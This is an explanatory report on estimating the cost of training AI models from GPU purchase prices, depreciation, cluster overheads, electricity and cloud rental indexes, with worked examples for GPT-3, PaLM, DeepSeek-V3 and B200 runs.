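Overall, the evidence since 2023 suggests that GPUs do useful work for more than two years. That doesn't mean analysts should simply use six years, because a chip loses much of its value before then.

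### What a GPU costs

The purchase price is uncertain because NVIDIA doesn't publish list prices for data-centre GPUs. Cottier collected prices from press releases, news articles and expert estimates, and used the credible price closest to each chip's release date. The prices he found were usually similar, but choosing another version of a chip or another date can change the result. Cottier and colleagues later used $11,458 for a V100 with more memory, 27% above the 2023 figure.

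Shortages move prices further. In an example Cottier cites, the price of the 40-gigabyte A100 soon rose from about $10,000 to $15,000, and the 80-gigabyte version went from about $12,000 to $17,500. Cottier treated 1.5-fold swings as typical from 2019 onwards.

The largest buyers probably pay less than any published price. Cottier assumed that NVIDIA's customers sign non-disclosure agreements and guessed that the biggest purchases were made at half the public price, but he had no contract price to check this against. Industry developers were involved in 77% of the systems in his dataset. If all of them got this discount, the true costs would be 39% lower than his estimates on average. He also suggested replacing the retail price with the chip's estimated manufacturing cost, but this gives a bound rather than a best estimate.

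Prices also explain why Cottier had two cost estimates for GPT-3. When he used the price-performance trend for all GPUs instead of the V100's own price, he estimated that the training run cost $700,000. That trend includes gaming GPUs, which give more FLOP/s per dollar. The older data-centre GPUs in his dataset were about 2.5 times worse than the trend on average, though the V100 and A100 started out much closer to it. He attributed the gap mainly to the premium that NVIDIA charges for data-centre chips, perhaps to start negotiations from a high price. Data-centre chips also exchange data with one another faster, which matters for training but isn't measured by FLOP/s.

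### Letting the value decline each year

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues replaced the fixed replacement time with a steady loss of value. They assumed that a GPU loses value at the rate at which newer GPUs improve, 0.14 OOMs per year:

value after t years = purchase price × 10^(−0.14t)

A GPU keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. This value is close to what Rajgopal calls replacement value, the cost today of buying the same amount of useful work. A company's accounts instead spread the historical cost, which is the price it paid, over time.

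The cost of a training run is then the value that the GPUs lose while it lasts. For a run of T years, the exact formula is:

cost = value at start × number of chips × (1 − 10^(−0.14T))

The difficulty is that this requires the training time and the number of chips separately, and developers often disclose neither. Chip-hours are easier to estimate, because they follow from the training compute and the speed of each chip. Cottier and colleagues therefore treated the loss of value as a straight line, with the slope that the curve has at the start of training. That slope is 0.14 × ln 10, or 0.32 per year:

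cost ≈ value at start per chip × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

For a one-year run, the approximation gives 32% of the starting value, while the exact formula gives 28%. For a three-month run, they give 8.1% and 7.7%.

Under the original method, a year of use costs the purchase price divided by the replacement time in years, so 32% a year for new hardware under the new assumption is equivalent to a replacement time of 1 ÷ 0.32, or about 3.1 years. For a run that starts when the chips are a year old, their starting value is 72% of the purchase price, and the equivalent replacement time is 4.3 years. These figures aren't forecasts of when the owner will get rid of the chips, whose value in this model never reaches zero.

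So for new chips, the 2024 model makes each hour about a third cheaper than Cottier's two years did, before any other costs.

### Checking the decline against actual prices

We can test a price decline of 0.14 OOMs per year against second-hand prices. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on discarded GPUs, collected prices from eBay. By March 2026, the price of the 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen to $1,900, a drop of 84.2% in just under six years. At 0.14 OOMs per year, the drop would have been 85%.

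The model fits the older V100 much less well. The V100's price had fallen by 99.4% in almost eight years, to about $60 each when bought in batches, while the model predicts a fall of 92%, to roughly $800. NVIDIA dropped support for the V100's generation from its CUDA software in August 2025, which may explain part of the difference. *DumpsterCluster* finds that GPUs lose value faster as they age.

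GPUs may also lose value more slowly at first than the 2024 model predicts. In 2023, Cottier looked at how the prices of six NVIDIA GPUs changed in the two years after release. The A100 fell by about 15% and the K80 by 20%, while the V100 rose by 20%. On average, the six prices fell by 7%, whereas the 2024 model would predict a 48% drop. The chip shortage around 2020 explains some of this difference, and these were prices for new chips rather than used ones. Still, most frontier training uses recent hardware, so the model may overstate how much value the hardware loses during those runs.

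There is also a reason to think that 0.14 is too low. It comes from GPU speeds in FP32 and leaves out the one-time gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which make old chips obsolete faster. Cottier and colleagues tested several rates:

| Loss of value (OOMs per year) | Equivalent replacement time for new chips | Average change in estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.3 years | −15% |
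| 0.14 | 3.1 years | (main estimate) |
| 0.18 | 2.4 years | +10% |
| 0.30 | 1.4 years | +30% |

The costs change much less than the replacement times do because two effects partly cancel out. When chips lose value faster, a run uses up a larger share of their value, but they are also worth less by the time the run starts.

The estimate also depends on the start date, which analysts usually have to guess. Cottier and colleagues assumed that buyers received their GPUs 90 days after the chip went on the market, and that developers finished training 60 days before publication. Longer or shorter gaps changed the estimates by −4% to +10% on average.

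### Servers, networks and electricity

Training a large model takes many GPUs, usually housed eight to a server, and a fast network to connect the servers. In 2023 Cottier left out the servers and network, and guessed that this made his cost estimates about 20% too low. The 2024 estimate of their added cost is far higher.

Cottier and colleagues compared the price of NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX servers with the price of eight separate GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. For other chips they used the average, 1.64. The difference pays for CPUs, memory, the links between the GPUs and the seller's markup.

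The multiplier for the network between servers is based on an estimate for H100 clusters, in which the network makes up 19% of the total cost. The servers make up the other 81%, so the total is 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23, times the cost of the servers. Clusters of 4,096 or more GPUs need another layer of switches, which raises the network's share to 20%.

The multipliers combine to 1.64 × 1.23 = 2.02, so a GPU in a working cluster costs about twice as much as the GPU by itself. This extra cost more than offsets the saving from the longer equivalent replacement time.

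For GPT-3, the changes nearly cancel out. Multiplying the V100's $11,458 price by 1.69 for the server and 1.23 for the network gives $23,800. OpenAI's run would have started about 1.7 years after buyers could get the chip, when this value would have fallen to about $13,700. A year of use costs 32% of that, or $0.50 per hour, almost the same as Cottier's original $0.52. At 3.55 million chip-hours, the run costs $1.8 million either way. The figures agree by luck, since the 2024 method would give a much higher hourly cost than the 2023 one for a run on brand-new chips.

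An analyst who starts with the price of a whole server should skip the first multiplier. *DumpsterCluster* puts a system with eight B200s at around $600,000, or $75,000 per GPU. Adding the network brings this to $92,000, and a year's use of new hardware then costs about $3.40 per hour. At 35% of the B200's dense BF16 peak:

2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $3.40 = 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $120 million, before electricity.

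Electricity is a running cost, so there is nothing to amortize:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

The rated power is per chip, in kilowatts, and includes the chip's share of the server. Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average. Cooling and power distribution add 10% to that draw in the data centres of the largest companies and 25% elsewhere.

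The electricity used to train GPT-3 has been estimated directly, at 1,287 megawatt-hours. At $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $167,000, or about five cents per chip-hour. The total is 15% of Cottier's $1.1 million estimate for the hardware. Across the frontier models in the 2024 paper, electricity averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. The GPUs and other AI chips accounted for 44%, the rest of the servers for 29% and the network between them for 17%.

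To include electricity in FLOP/$, an analyst can add its hourly cost to the hourly hardware cost and divide peak throughput × utilization by the sum. This still leaves out the data-centre building, staff, maintenance, and interest on any loan used to buy the hardware.

### Should a run bear the full cost of its cluster?

Some analysts prefer the acquisition cost, which is what the developer paid for the whole cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. The amortized cost of the final run, including energy, was $40 million.

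A twentyfold gap between acquisition cost and amortized cost is not unusual, because a run normally uses only a small part of a cluster's life. On new hardware, a 100-day run uses up about 9% of the value, so the acquisition cost is about 11 times the amortized cost. The ratio is higher for shorter runs and older chips.

Acquisition cost is the better figure for judging who can afford to compete, because someone has to buy the whole cluster before even a 100-day training run can start. A newcomer that can't rent enough GPUs from a cloud provider has to raise the full $800 million. Acquisition cost also shows how much a company is betting on the success of AI. If models turn out to be unprofitable, the resale value of GPUs will probably collapse at the same time, and the owner won't recover the part of the price that amortization assigns to later years.

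After a training run ends, the owner of a GPU cluster can train the next model on it, run finished models for customers or rent it out. Charging the cluster's full price to each model would therefore count the same GPUs several times.

Suppose a company buys 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each, or $375 million, and plans to use them for 18 months. It spends six months on experiments, three on the final training run and nine on serving customers. Developing the model takes up half of that time, so it accounts for half of the price, about $188 million, including about $63 million for the final run. Assigning the full price to each activity would add up to more than the company spent.

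However, amortization makes reusing GPUs look easier than it is. Part of a training run may need repeating, so the developer can't always promise the GPUs to someone else from a fixed date. Customer demand varies from hour to hour and rarely fills a large cluster the day after training ends. Selling the GPUs means finding a buyer and moving the hardware, and the developer may then struggle to get new ones in time for the next model. The resulting idle time leaves fewer hours over which to spread the price, so a realistic amortized cost per hour is higher than the price divided by every hour in the period.

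These frictions are a reason to choose a shorter replacement time, but not to attribute the GPUs' full purchase price to one training run. The amortized cost is the right estimate of what it cost to train a particular model, while the acquisition cost is the right estimate of how much money a developer needs up front. FLOP/$, as the purchase-price method defines it, gives only the amortized cost.

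## The rental-price method: dividing throughput by the hourly rate

The rental-price method uses the hourly price of renting a GPU in place of the purchase price and the replacement time. A developer who rents GPUs doesn't need to know how long they will last or what they will be worth afterwards, because the cloud company takes on those risks and includes them in the hourly price.

### The formula

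Cloud companies quote prices per hour and manufacturers quote throughput per second, so the formula needs a factor of 3,600:

FLOP/$ = peak throughput × utilization × 3,600 ÷ hourly price per chip

An analyst who already knows how many chip-hours a run took can skip FLOP/$ altogether:

training cost = chip-hours × hourly price per chip

Utilization only matters if the chip-hours have to come from the training compute:

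chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × utilization × 3,600)

Cottier and colleagues priced chip-hours this way for their 2024 paper, using 90 cloud rental prices from 2015 to 2023. They matched each model to a price for the same kind of chip from around the publication date. They guessed the cloud provider from the developer, using Google Cloud for Google's laboratories and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI.

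The price has to be for a single chip. Cloud companies often rent out GPUs in servers of eight, and Google has quoted prices for its TPUs by the core, with two cores to a chip. Mixing up the units makes the estimate wrong by a factor of eight in the first case and two in the second.

### Lambda's estimate for GPT-3

Lambda used this method in 2020 to estimate what GPT-3 would cost to train on rented V100s. It assumed that each GPU achieved 28 TFLOP/s and cost $1.50 an hour, the lowest price it could find for a three-year reservation:

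28 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds ÷ $1.50 = 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/$

Dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by this FLOP-per-dollar figure gives just under $4.7 million, which Lambda reported as $4.6 million. That is about four times the $1.1 million that Cottier got from the V100's purchase price.

The gap comes from differences in price and speed. Lambda's hourly price is 2.9 times the $0.52 that Cottier's assumptions imply. Cottier also assumed a higher speed, 35% of 112 TFLOP/s, which is 39.2 TFLOP/s, or 1.4 times Lambda's 28. Together, these differences give a factor of about 4.1 (2.9 × 1.4).

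Only the factor of 2.9 relates to renting. The factor of 1.4 comes from different utilization figures, and it disappears if both estimates use the same number of chip-hours. GPT-3's roughly 3.55 million chip-hours cost $5.3 million at Lambda's price and $1.8 million at Cottier's.

### What the hourly price pays for

Cottier's $0.52 covers only the GPU. A rental price covers hardware, electricity and maintenance, so his 2023 report for Epoch AI describes cloud prices as a way to account for all three without estimating each one. The rental price also has to cover the building, the cloud company's staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and a profit.

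The V100 figures show roughly how much each part matters. Multiplying $0.52 by 1.69 for the rest of the server and 1.23 for the network gives $1.07, and electricity adds about five cents. That leaves $0.38 of Lambda's $1.50 for the building, staff, idle hours and profit. If customers rented the chips 85% of the time, the $1.12 for equipment and electricity would become $1.32 per rented hour, leaving only $0.18.

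This split depends heavily on the two-year replacement time. With a four-year replacement time, equipment and electricity cost $0.59 an hour, and the remainder grows to $0.91.

When Cottier and colleagues compared the two approaches across many models, the estimates from rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from purchase prices, even though the purchase-price estimates included servers, networks and electricity. They think the rental estimates are too high for most frontier models, because the developers usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. But the two approaches gave almost the same growth in costs, 2.5-fold a year from rental prices and 2.4-fold from purchase prices. A roughly constant markup has little effect on a growth rate, so rental prices are more trustworthy for trends than for the cost of any one model.

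Sellers also differ in what their prices include, so a rental index needs a standard product. *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) defines one for an index of Chinese rents from Shanghai Metals Market, a company that reports commodity prices. The product is a whole server with eight H100s, and the price includes value-added tax and the electricity that the GPUs use. The index also converts other chips, such as the A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, into H100 equivalents. An analyst should therefore use the index with the H100's peak throughput, even for a run on A100s.

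### On-demand, committed and interruptible prices

The same chip in the same data centre can have several prices, depending on the rental terms. Shanghai Metals Market's price list for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia has four categories: on-demand, preemptible, one-year commitment and three-year commitment (*Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"*, 2026).

On-demand customers can start and stop renting at any time. Committed customers get a lower hourly price by agreeing to pay for a fixed term, whether or not they use the chips. Preemptible or interruptible chips are usually the cheapest, but the cloud company can take them back at short notice, so they suit small jobs that can stop and resume. Interruptible prices are a poor guide to the cost of a frontier training run, because it needs thousands of chips at once and losing a few can halt the rest.

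In 2022, Google charged $3.22 per chip-hour for on-demand use of its TPU v4. It discounted that price by 37% for customers who committed to one year and by 55% for those who committed to three.

| Commitment | Price per chip-hour | FLOP/$ compared with on-demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.22 | 1 |
| One year | $2.03 | 1.6 times |
| Three years | $1.45 | 2.2 times |

A discount raises FLOP/$ by more than its own percentage, because the price is in the denominator. A 55% discount cuts a $1 price to $0.45, which multiplies FLOP/$ by about 2.2 (1 ÷ 0.45).

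A customer who commits for a year pays for all 8,760 hours at 63% of the on-demand price, so the commitment saves money only if they need the chips for more than 63% of the year. For the three-year commitment, the break-even point is 45%.

The gap was similar for NVIDIA's H100 in January 2026. The middle half of on-demand prices ran from $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, while longer contracts cost $1.50 to $2.05, according to the price history that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, publishes alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The midpoint of the contract range is about 32% lower than the on-demand midpoint.

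### Three estimates for PaLM

In 2022, Lennart Heim made three estimates of what it would cost an outside customer to train PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, on rented hardware: $17 million, $23.1 million and $9.2 million. Training PaLM took about 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The $17 million figure is the number of chip-hours used to train PaLM multiplied by an hourly price per chip. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, or 8.4 million chip-hours in all. That comes to $17 million at the one-year committed price of $2.03 per chip-hour, $27 million at the on-demand price, and $12 million with a three-year commitment.

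The $23.1 million figure instead divides PaLM's training compute by the FLOP/$ of an older chip, the TPU v3. That chip has a peak of 123 TFLOP/s and cost $2 an hour, and the estimate assumes 50% utilization:

123 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $2 = 1.11 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

Google didn't train PaLM on a TPU v3, so the figure estimates what the same number of operations would cost on that chip.

The training would cost $9.2 million only if each dollar bought 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 2.5 times as many as on the TPU v3. An A100 running at half its 16-bit peak would provide that many FLOP per dollar if it rented for about $2.02 an hour.

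The estimate based on chip-hours is the best of the three because it uses the right chip and doesn't require guessing utilization. It also counts downtime and repeated steps, which an estimate based on compute and utilization can miss. Google reported 46.2% utilization for PaLM's training, but 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 8.4 million chip-hours is only 31% of the TPU v4's peak of 275 TFLOP/s, partly because the hours include that lost time. Using PaLM's compute and 46.2% utilization would give 5.6 million chip-hours and a cost of $11 million at the same hourly price, a third less than the $17 million based on actual chip-hours.

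None of the three is what Google spent, since Google makes and owns its TPUs.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the assumed $2

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same method to estimate the training cost of its DeepSeek-V3 model. In its December 2024 technical report, the company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with the same BF16 peak but slower connections between chips.

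| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

There are two things to check here, the hours and the price.

The hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

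6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over 2.664 million chip-hours, this works out at 343 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak. The FP8 comparison matters because DeepSeek did much of the training in FP8. Both shares are within the range that other developers have reported. Applying Cottier's 35% to the BF16 peak, without knowing the chip-hours, would have given an estimate of $5.3 million for pretraining, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure. The match is partly luck, since 35% of the FP8 peak would have given half as much.

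The price was also reasonable, but only for a customer with a long contract. According to SemiAnalysis, the middle half of longer H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024. On-demand prices ranged from $2.85 to $3.15, and SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, averaged $3.91. DeepSeek's chip-hours would have cost $7.9 million to $8.8 million at the on-demand prices and $10.9 million at the index price.

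So the $5.576 million is an estimate of what the final run would have cost a customer renting at a good price, not what DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

### How much "the" rental price varies at one date

Several indexes of current GPU rental prices are now available, but they differ. In late November and early December 2026, four indexes of the rental price of NVIDIA's B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. At 35% of the B200's dense BF16 peak, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours. The run would cost $234 million at the lowest of these prices and $315 million at the highest.

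Both figures are between 1.9 and 2.6 times the $120 million, excluding electricity, that the purchase-price method gave for the same run on new B200s. This is similar to the factor of two that Cottier and colleagues found for older chips.

Publishers of GPU price indexes sample different parts of the market. Two important parts are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which specialize in renting out GPUs.

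SemiAnalysis collects prices every hour from both groups and from marketplaces where smaller owners offer their GPUs. It gives hyperscalers more weight. Its H100 index also includes surveys of contract prices, but its B200 index uses only the automatically collected prices.

Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes cover a narrower part of the market. Both measure hourly on-demand prices at neoclouds and leave out hyperscalers, according to *The new currency for the AI economy* from the exchange operator CME Group, which plans to offer futures contracts on them.

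Another company, Ornn, bases its index on completed trades instead of advertised prices, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto. This venture capital firm led a $33 million investment in Ornn, so it has a stake in the company's success. Still, an analyst would in principle want completed trades, because an advertised price may be one that nobody has paid.

S&P Global began publishing daily US prices for GPU compute on December 1, 2026, as 吳 reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026). It covers the H100, H200, B200 and B300, lists on-demand and interruptible prices separately, and quotes prices per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. Only the price per GPU-hour belongs in the FLOP/$ formula. The token price isn't a good substitute, even for tracking the direction of the market, because it moved opposite to GPU rents in 2026, as Phillips found in *AI prices are soaring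 and crashing at the same time* (2026).

The type of seller can matter more than the choice between indexes. In March and April 2026, on-demand H100s at hyperscalers cost about $7.40 to $7.50 an hour by one measure, roughly three times the price at neoclouds. SemiAnalysis' H100 index was only $2.80 in March, although it gives hyperscalers more weight. The index may be this low because SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices move with the market, and a hyperscaler's list price may stay the same for months.

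Advertised prices also tend to be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using the advertised price instead would raise a cost estimate by 29%.

CF Benchmarks (2026), which designed its own H100 index, says that no single reference price is widely established. An analyst should therefore report which index a price came from, whether it is on-demand or committed, and its date. The date matters even within a year, since SemiAnalysis' page listed the B200 at only $3.68 in spring 2026.

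The best rental price to use depends on the developer. For a start-up that rents from neoclouds, Silicon Data's or Ornn's index reflects the market better than a hyperscaler's list price. For a company with a long-term contract, all the on-demand indexes are probably too high, and the price of a contract of the same length, signed at the same time, is better. *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that SemiAnalysis surveys neoclouds and their customers about such prices, for terms of up to five years.

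### Why large developers usually pay less than the on-demand price

On-demand customers can leave at any time, so the cloud company has to keep GPUs ready for them and bear the cost when those GPUs sit idle. The company can offer a discount to a customer who signs for three years, because the contract removes most of that risk and can help the company borrow money to buy the GPUs.

Large customers can negotiate, too. The University of Chicago estimates what its computing cluster's work would have cost in the cloud, but warns in *Value Delivered* that nobody renting on that scale would pay list prices, because they would negotiate discounts for committed use or use interruptible capacity. The largest AI developers use far more GPUs than a university does, and some of them have close partnerships with their cloud providers.

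Outsiders rarely see the resulting prices. SemiAnalysis, whose staff help AI developers find GPUs to rent, compares the search for a cluster to buying drugs. When the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked for comments in 2026 on how its rules should apply to contracts based on computing prices, it observed that the market is fragmented and that buyers and sellers set prices mainly in private deals (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, 2026).

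These are good reasons to expect large developers to pay less than on-demand prices, but shortages are an exception. In a shortage, GPUs may not be available at the listed on-demand price. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a developer who needed a large cluster at once could not rent one at that price. During that time, the price of longer contracts rose to between $2.00 and $2.70 an hour, which overlaps with the on-demand prices of a month or two earlier.

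Old contracts are another exception, because a customer who signed when prices were high keeps paying the old rate after the market falls. In the second half of 2023, longer H100 contracts cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour. By July 2025, the same chip rented on demand for $2.25 to $3.00 an hour.

A large lease at the end of 2026 may also have cost more than the index prices. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut its price for Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). If these are prices per chip-hour, even the lower one is above the highest of the four B200 indexes. The comparison is loose, because Blackwell also includes faster and more expensive chips than the B200, and a lease may include services that an index leaves out. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the biggest customers always pay the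 least.

### What the chip-hours of a run leave out

Multiplying chip-hours by an hourly price gives the cost of the GPUs while the run is using them, but the developer's bill is larger. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* adds up the other costs for an example cluster of 4,096 GPUs, rented for three years from a hyperscaler or from a neocloud-style provider in its "gold" or "silver" tier.

| Provider | GPUs, per month | Everything, per month | Extra |
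|---|---|---|---|
| Gold tier | $5.43 million | $5.54 million | 2% |
| Silver tier | $5.90 million | $6.20 million | 5% |
| Hyperscaler | $6.42 million | $6.99 million | 9% |

At the hyperscaler, the largest extra item is a support contract for $321,000 a month. Setting up the cluster costs $3.3 million once, or about $91,000 a month over three years, and debugging costs another $17,000 a month. The example includes less than $2,000 a month for storage, which is little for a cluster of this size, but even a hundred times as much storage would add only about 3% to the bill. An analyst can ignore these items in a cost estimate that is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

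Failures can cost more. A second part of the calculator covers a cluster of 5,184 GPUs running jobs on 4,096 of them. It gives a time between failures of 4.8 hours for the hyperscaler and the gold tier, which each lose 13.5% of their GPU time as a result, and 2.9 hours for the silver tier, which loses 28%. Each useful hour on the silver tier therefore costs 40% more than the quoted price.

A job that restarts on a spare server after a failure loses little time, but one that waits for a repair can lose hours or days. Experienced providers told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2% to 6% of their servers free as spares. The customer pays for those spares either directly or through a higher hourly price.

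An analyst should count this lost time only once. Chip-hours from a developer's own start-to-finish records, like PaLM's, already include it, but chip-hours calculated from training compute and a utilization measured while the run was going smoothly do not. Reflection AI's two utilization figures for Beam differ because only one accounts for lost time.

Reserved hours that nobody uses can matter more still. A developer with a committed contract pays for every hour of the term, so the effective price is:

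effective price per chip-hour = contract price ÷ share of reserved hours in use

A developer who pays $2 an hour but keeps the chips busy only 70% of the time effectively pays $2.86 for each hour of work. That is close to the on-demand prices of late 2024, so the idle time cancels most of the discount.

Developers can recover some of this money by renting the chips to others. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had reserved more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent them out (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Developers may not get back what they pay, particularly if many try to rent out servers at once.

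Minimum contract terms create the largest gap between what a training run costs and what a developer must commit to spend. The 6,144 chips that Google used for most of PaLM's training would cost $109 million for a year at the one-year price of $2.03 an hour. Heim's $17 million is the share of such contracts that one training run uses, which assumes that the customer has other work for the chips for the rest of the year. A customer who wanted only to train PaLM would spend less at the on-demand price, which totals $27 million, provided that Google had thousands of chips free for two months.

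## Which inputs give a lower bound on cost and which give an upper bound

A lower bound on the cost of a training run requires a low hardware price, a long replacement time and high utilization, all of which make the run cheaper. An upper bound requires a high price, a short replacement time and low utilization. In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier suggested two extensions to the purchase-price method for choosing these inputs. One replaces a GPU's retail price with its manufacturing cost, and the other infers the replacement time from rental prices. An analyst who applies both at once can get an upper bound while believing it is a lower bound.

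### What it costs to make a GPU

A company's gross margin on a product is the share of the selling price that remains after it has paid for production:

manufacturing cost = selling price × (1 − gross margin)

NVIDIA has no reason to sell a GPU for less than it costs to make. Using the manufacturing cost as the price therefore gives the highest FLOP/$ that hardware prices allow, and so a lower bound on training cost.

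The bound is sensitive to the margin because NVIDIA's margins are so high. At an 85% margin, a GPU costs 15% of its price to make, and at a 75% margin it costs 25%, so lowering the margin by ten percentage points raises the bound by two-thirds.

The investment bank Raymond James estimated that an H100 costs $3,320 to manufacture. If the chip sells for $30,000, roughly its retail price, the margin is 89%. In 2024 SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%, which implies a cost below $4,500 at the same price.

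Cottier and colleagues used the Raymond James figure and a breakdown of server costs to estimate that a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's standard cluster design, costs $8,665 per H100 to manufacture. That is 2.6 times the manufacturing cost of the chip, whereas at retail prices a cluster costs about twice as much as its GPUs. The likely reason is that NVIDIA earns a higher margin on the GPU than suppliers earn on the other parts, so removing the margins reduces the GPU's share of the total.

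The B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Of this, $2,900 is for memory and $1,100 is for advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic make up less than 15% of the cost.

Epoch AI made this estimate by adding up the costs of the parts. The manufacturer, TSMC, charges about $17,000 for a wafer of silicon, and between 40% and 70% of the large pieces cut from it work. The 192 gigabytes of memory cost $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Packaging was harder to price, so Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's packaging revenue comes from NVIDIA and divided it by the number of chips. Between 5% and 35% of packages fail their tests, and NVIDIA loses the silicon and memory inside them. At a failure rate of 20%, each working B200 uses 1.25 sets of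 these parts. Epoch AI sampled values from these ranges many times to get a distribution of total costs.

The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to the newsletter The Business Engineer, which implies a margin of 79% to 84% on the chip if Epoch AI's estimate of its manufacturing cost is right. NVIDIA's company-wide margin is lower, at 75%, according to Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*. These figures can both be right because NVIDIA sells most of these chips inside larger systems, on which Epoch AI thinks it earns a lower margin. Applying the company-wide margin to a $35,000 chip would give a manufacturing cost of $8,750, which is 37% above Epoch AI's estimate, so a lower bound based on it would be too high.

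Consider a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at 35% of their dense BF16 peak, which takes about 802,000 chip-hours. With Cottier's two-year replacement time, the choice of price changes the cost ninefold:

| Price used for each H100 | Price | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Retail price of the chip | $30,000 | $1.37 million |
| Manufacturing cost of the chip and its share of the cluster | $8,665 | $0.40 million |
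| Manufacturing cost of the chip | $3,320 | $0.15 million |

### Who pays close to manufacturing cost

Most developers pay far more for a GPU than it costs to make. Cottier guessed that the largest buyers pay half the public price, which for an H100 would be $15,000, or 4.5 times the manufacturing cost. That cost is still a valid lower bound on what these buyers pay, but a loose one.

Google comes closer because it designs its own TPUs. It has never sold the older generations, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues used two methods to estimate what these chips cost Google and took a value between the two results.

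The low estimate for a TPU is the $8,665 production cost of an H100 in a cluster, scaled by the TPU's speed relative to the H100 and adjusted for the date, since a given speed cost more to produce in earlier years. For the TPU v4, which has 28% of the H100's speed and a date factor of 1.48, this gives about $3,570, or $2,203 after removing the server's share. The estimate is low because it omits research and development, and because Google makes fewer chips than NVIDIA and pays Broadcom to help design them. The high estimate is the price of an NVIDIA GPU with the same performance, about $12,100, which includes NVIDIA's profit.

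The geometric mean of the two is $5,176. The same calculation gives between $5,054 and $5,463 for each of the three earlier generations, which is why the usual figure is about $5,000 per TPU.

If chips are replaced every two years, the chips for PaLM's 8.4 million chip-hours would cost $1.1 million at the low estimate, $2.5 million at the mean and $5.8 million at the high estimate. Heim's estimate from rental prices is $17 million, about three times the high estimate, though rent also covers servers, networks and electricity.

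Uncertainty about TPU prices affects estimates of cost trends as well as the costs of individual models. When Cottier and colleagues left out the models with estimated TPU costs, the estimated growth in training costs rose from 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

Companies that design their own chips also pay for the design. Live in the Future counts eight companies working on custom chips for inference and uses a design budget of $500 million in its calculations. That budget adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, but $500 if it makes a million. The design can therefore cost a small producer more than the manufacturing.

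NVIDIA also trains models on its own GPUs, and it spends only the manufacturing cost on each one. But when customers are waiting for GPUs, the selling price of $30,000 or more is closer to what NVIDIA gives up by keeping a GPU instead of selling it.

### Inferring replacement time from rent

Cottier's other extension replaces the assumed two years with a figure from the market:

replacement time = price of the chip ÷ rental price per hour

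A cloud company has to earn back the price of a GPU from rent before it replaces the GPU. If an H100 costs $30,000 and rents for $3.08 an hour, that takes 9,740 hours, or about 13 months. The $3.08 lies between the two measures of rental price that EconoTimes compared in October 2026. Earning back the $30,000 takes 15 months at the $2.74 that customers actually paid, and just under 12 months at the advertised $3.53.

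Cottier proposed two calculations to bracket the true replacement time. Dividing the manufacturing cost by the on-demand rent should give a lower bound, because the cost is low and the rent is high. Dividing the retail price by the most heavily discounted rent should give something close to an upper bound.

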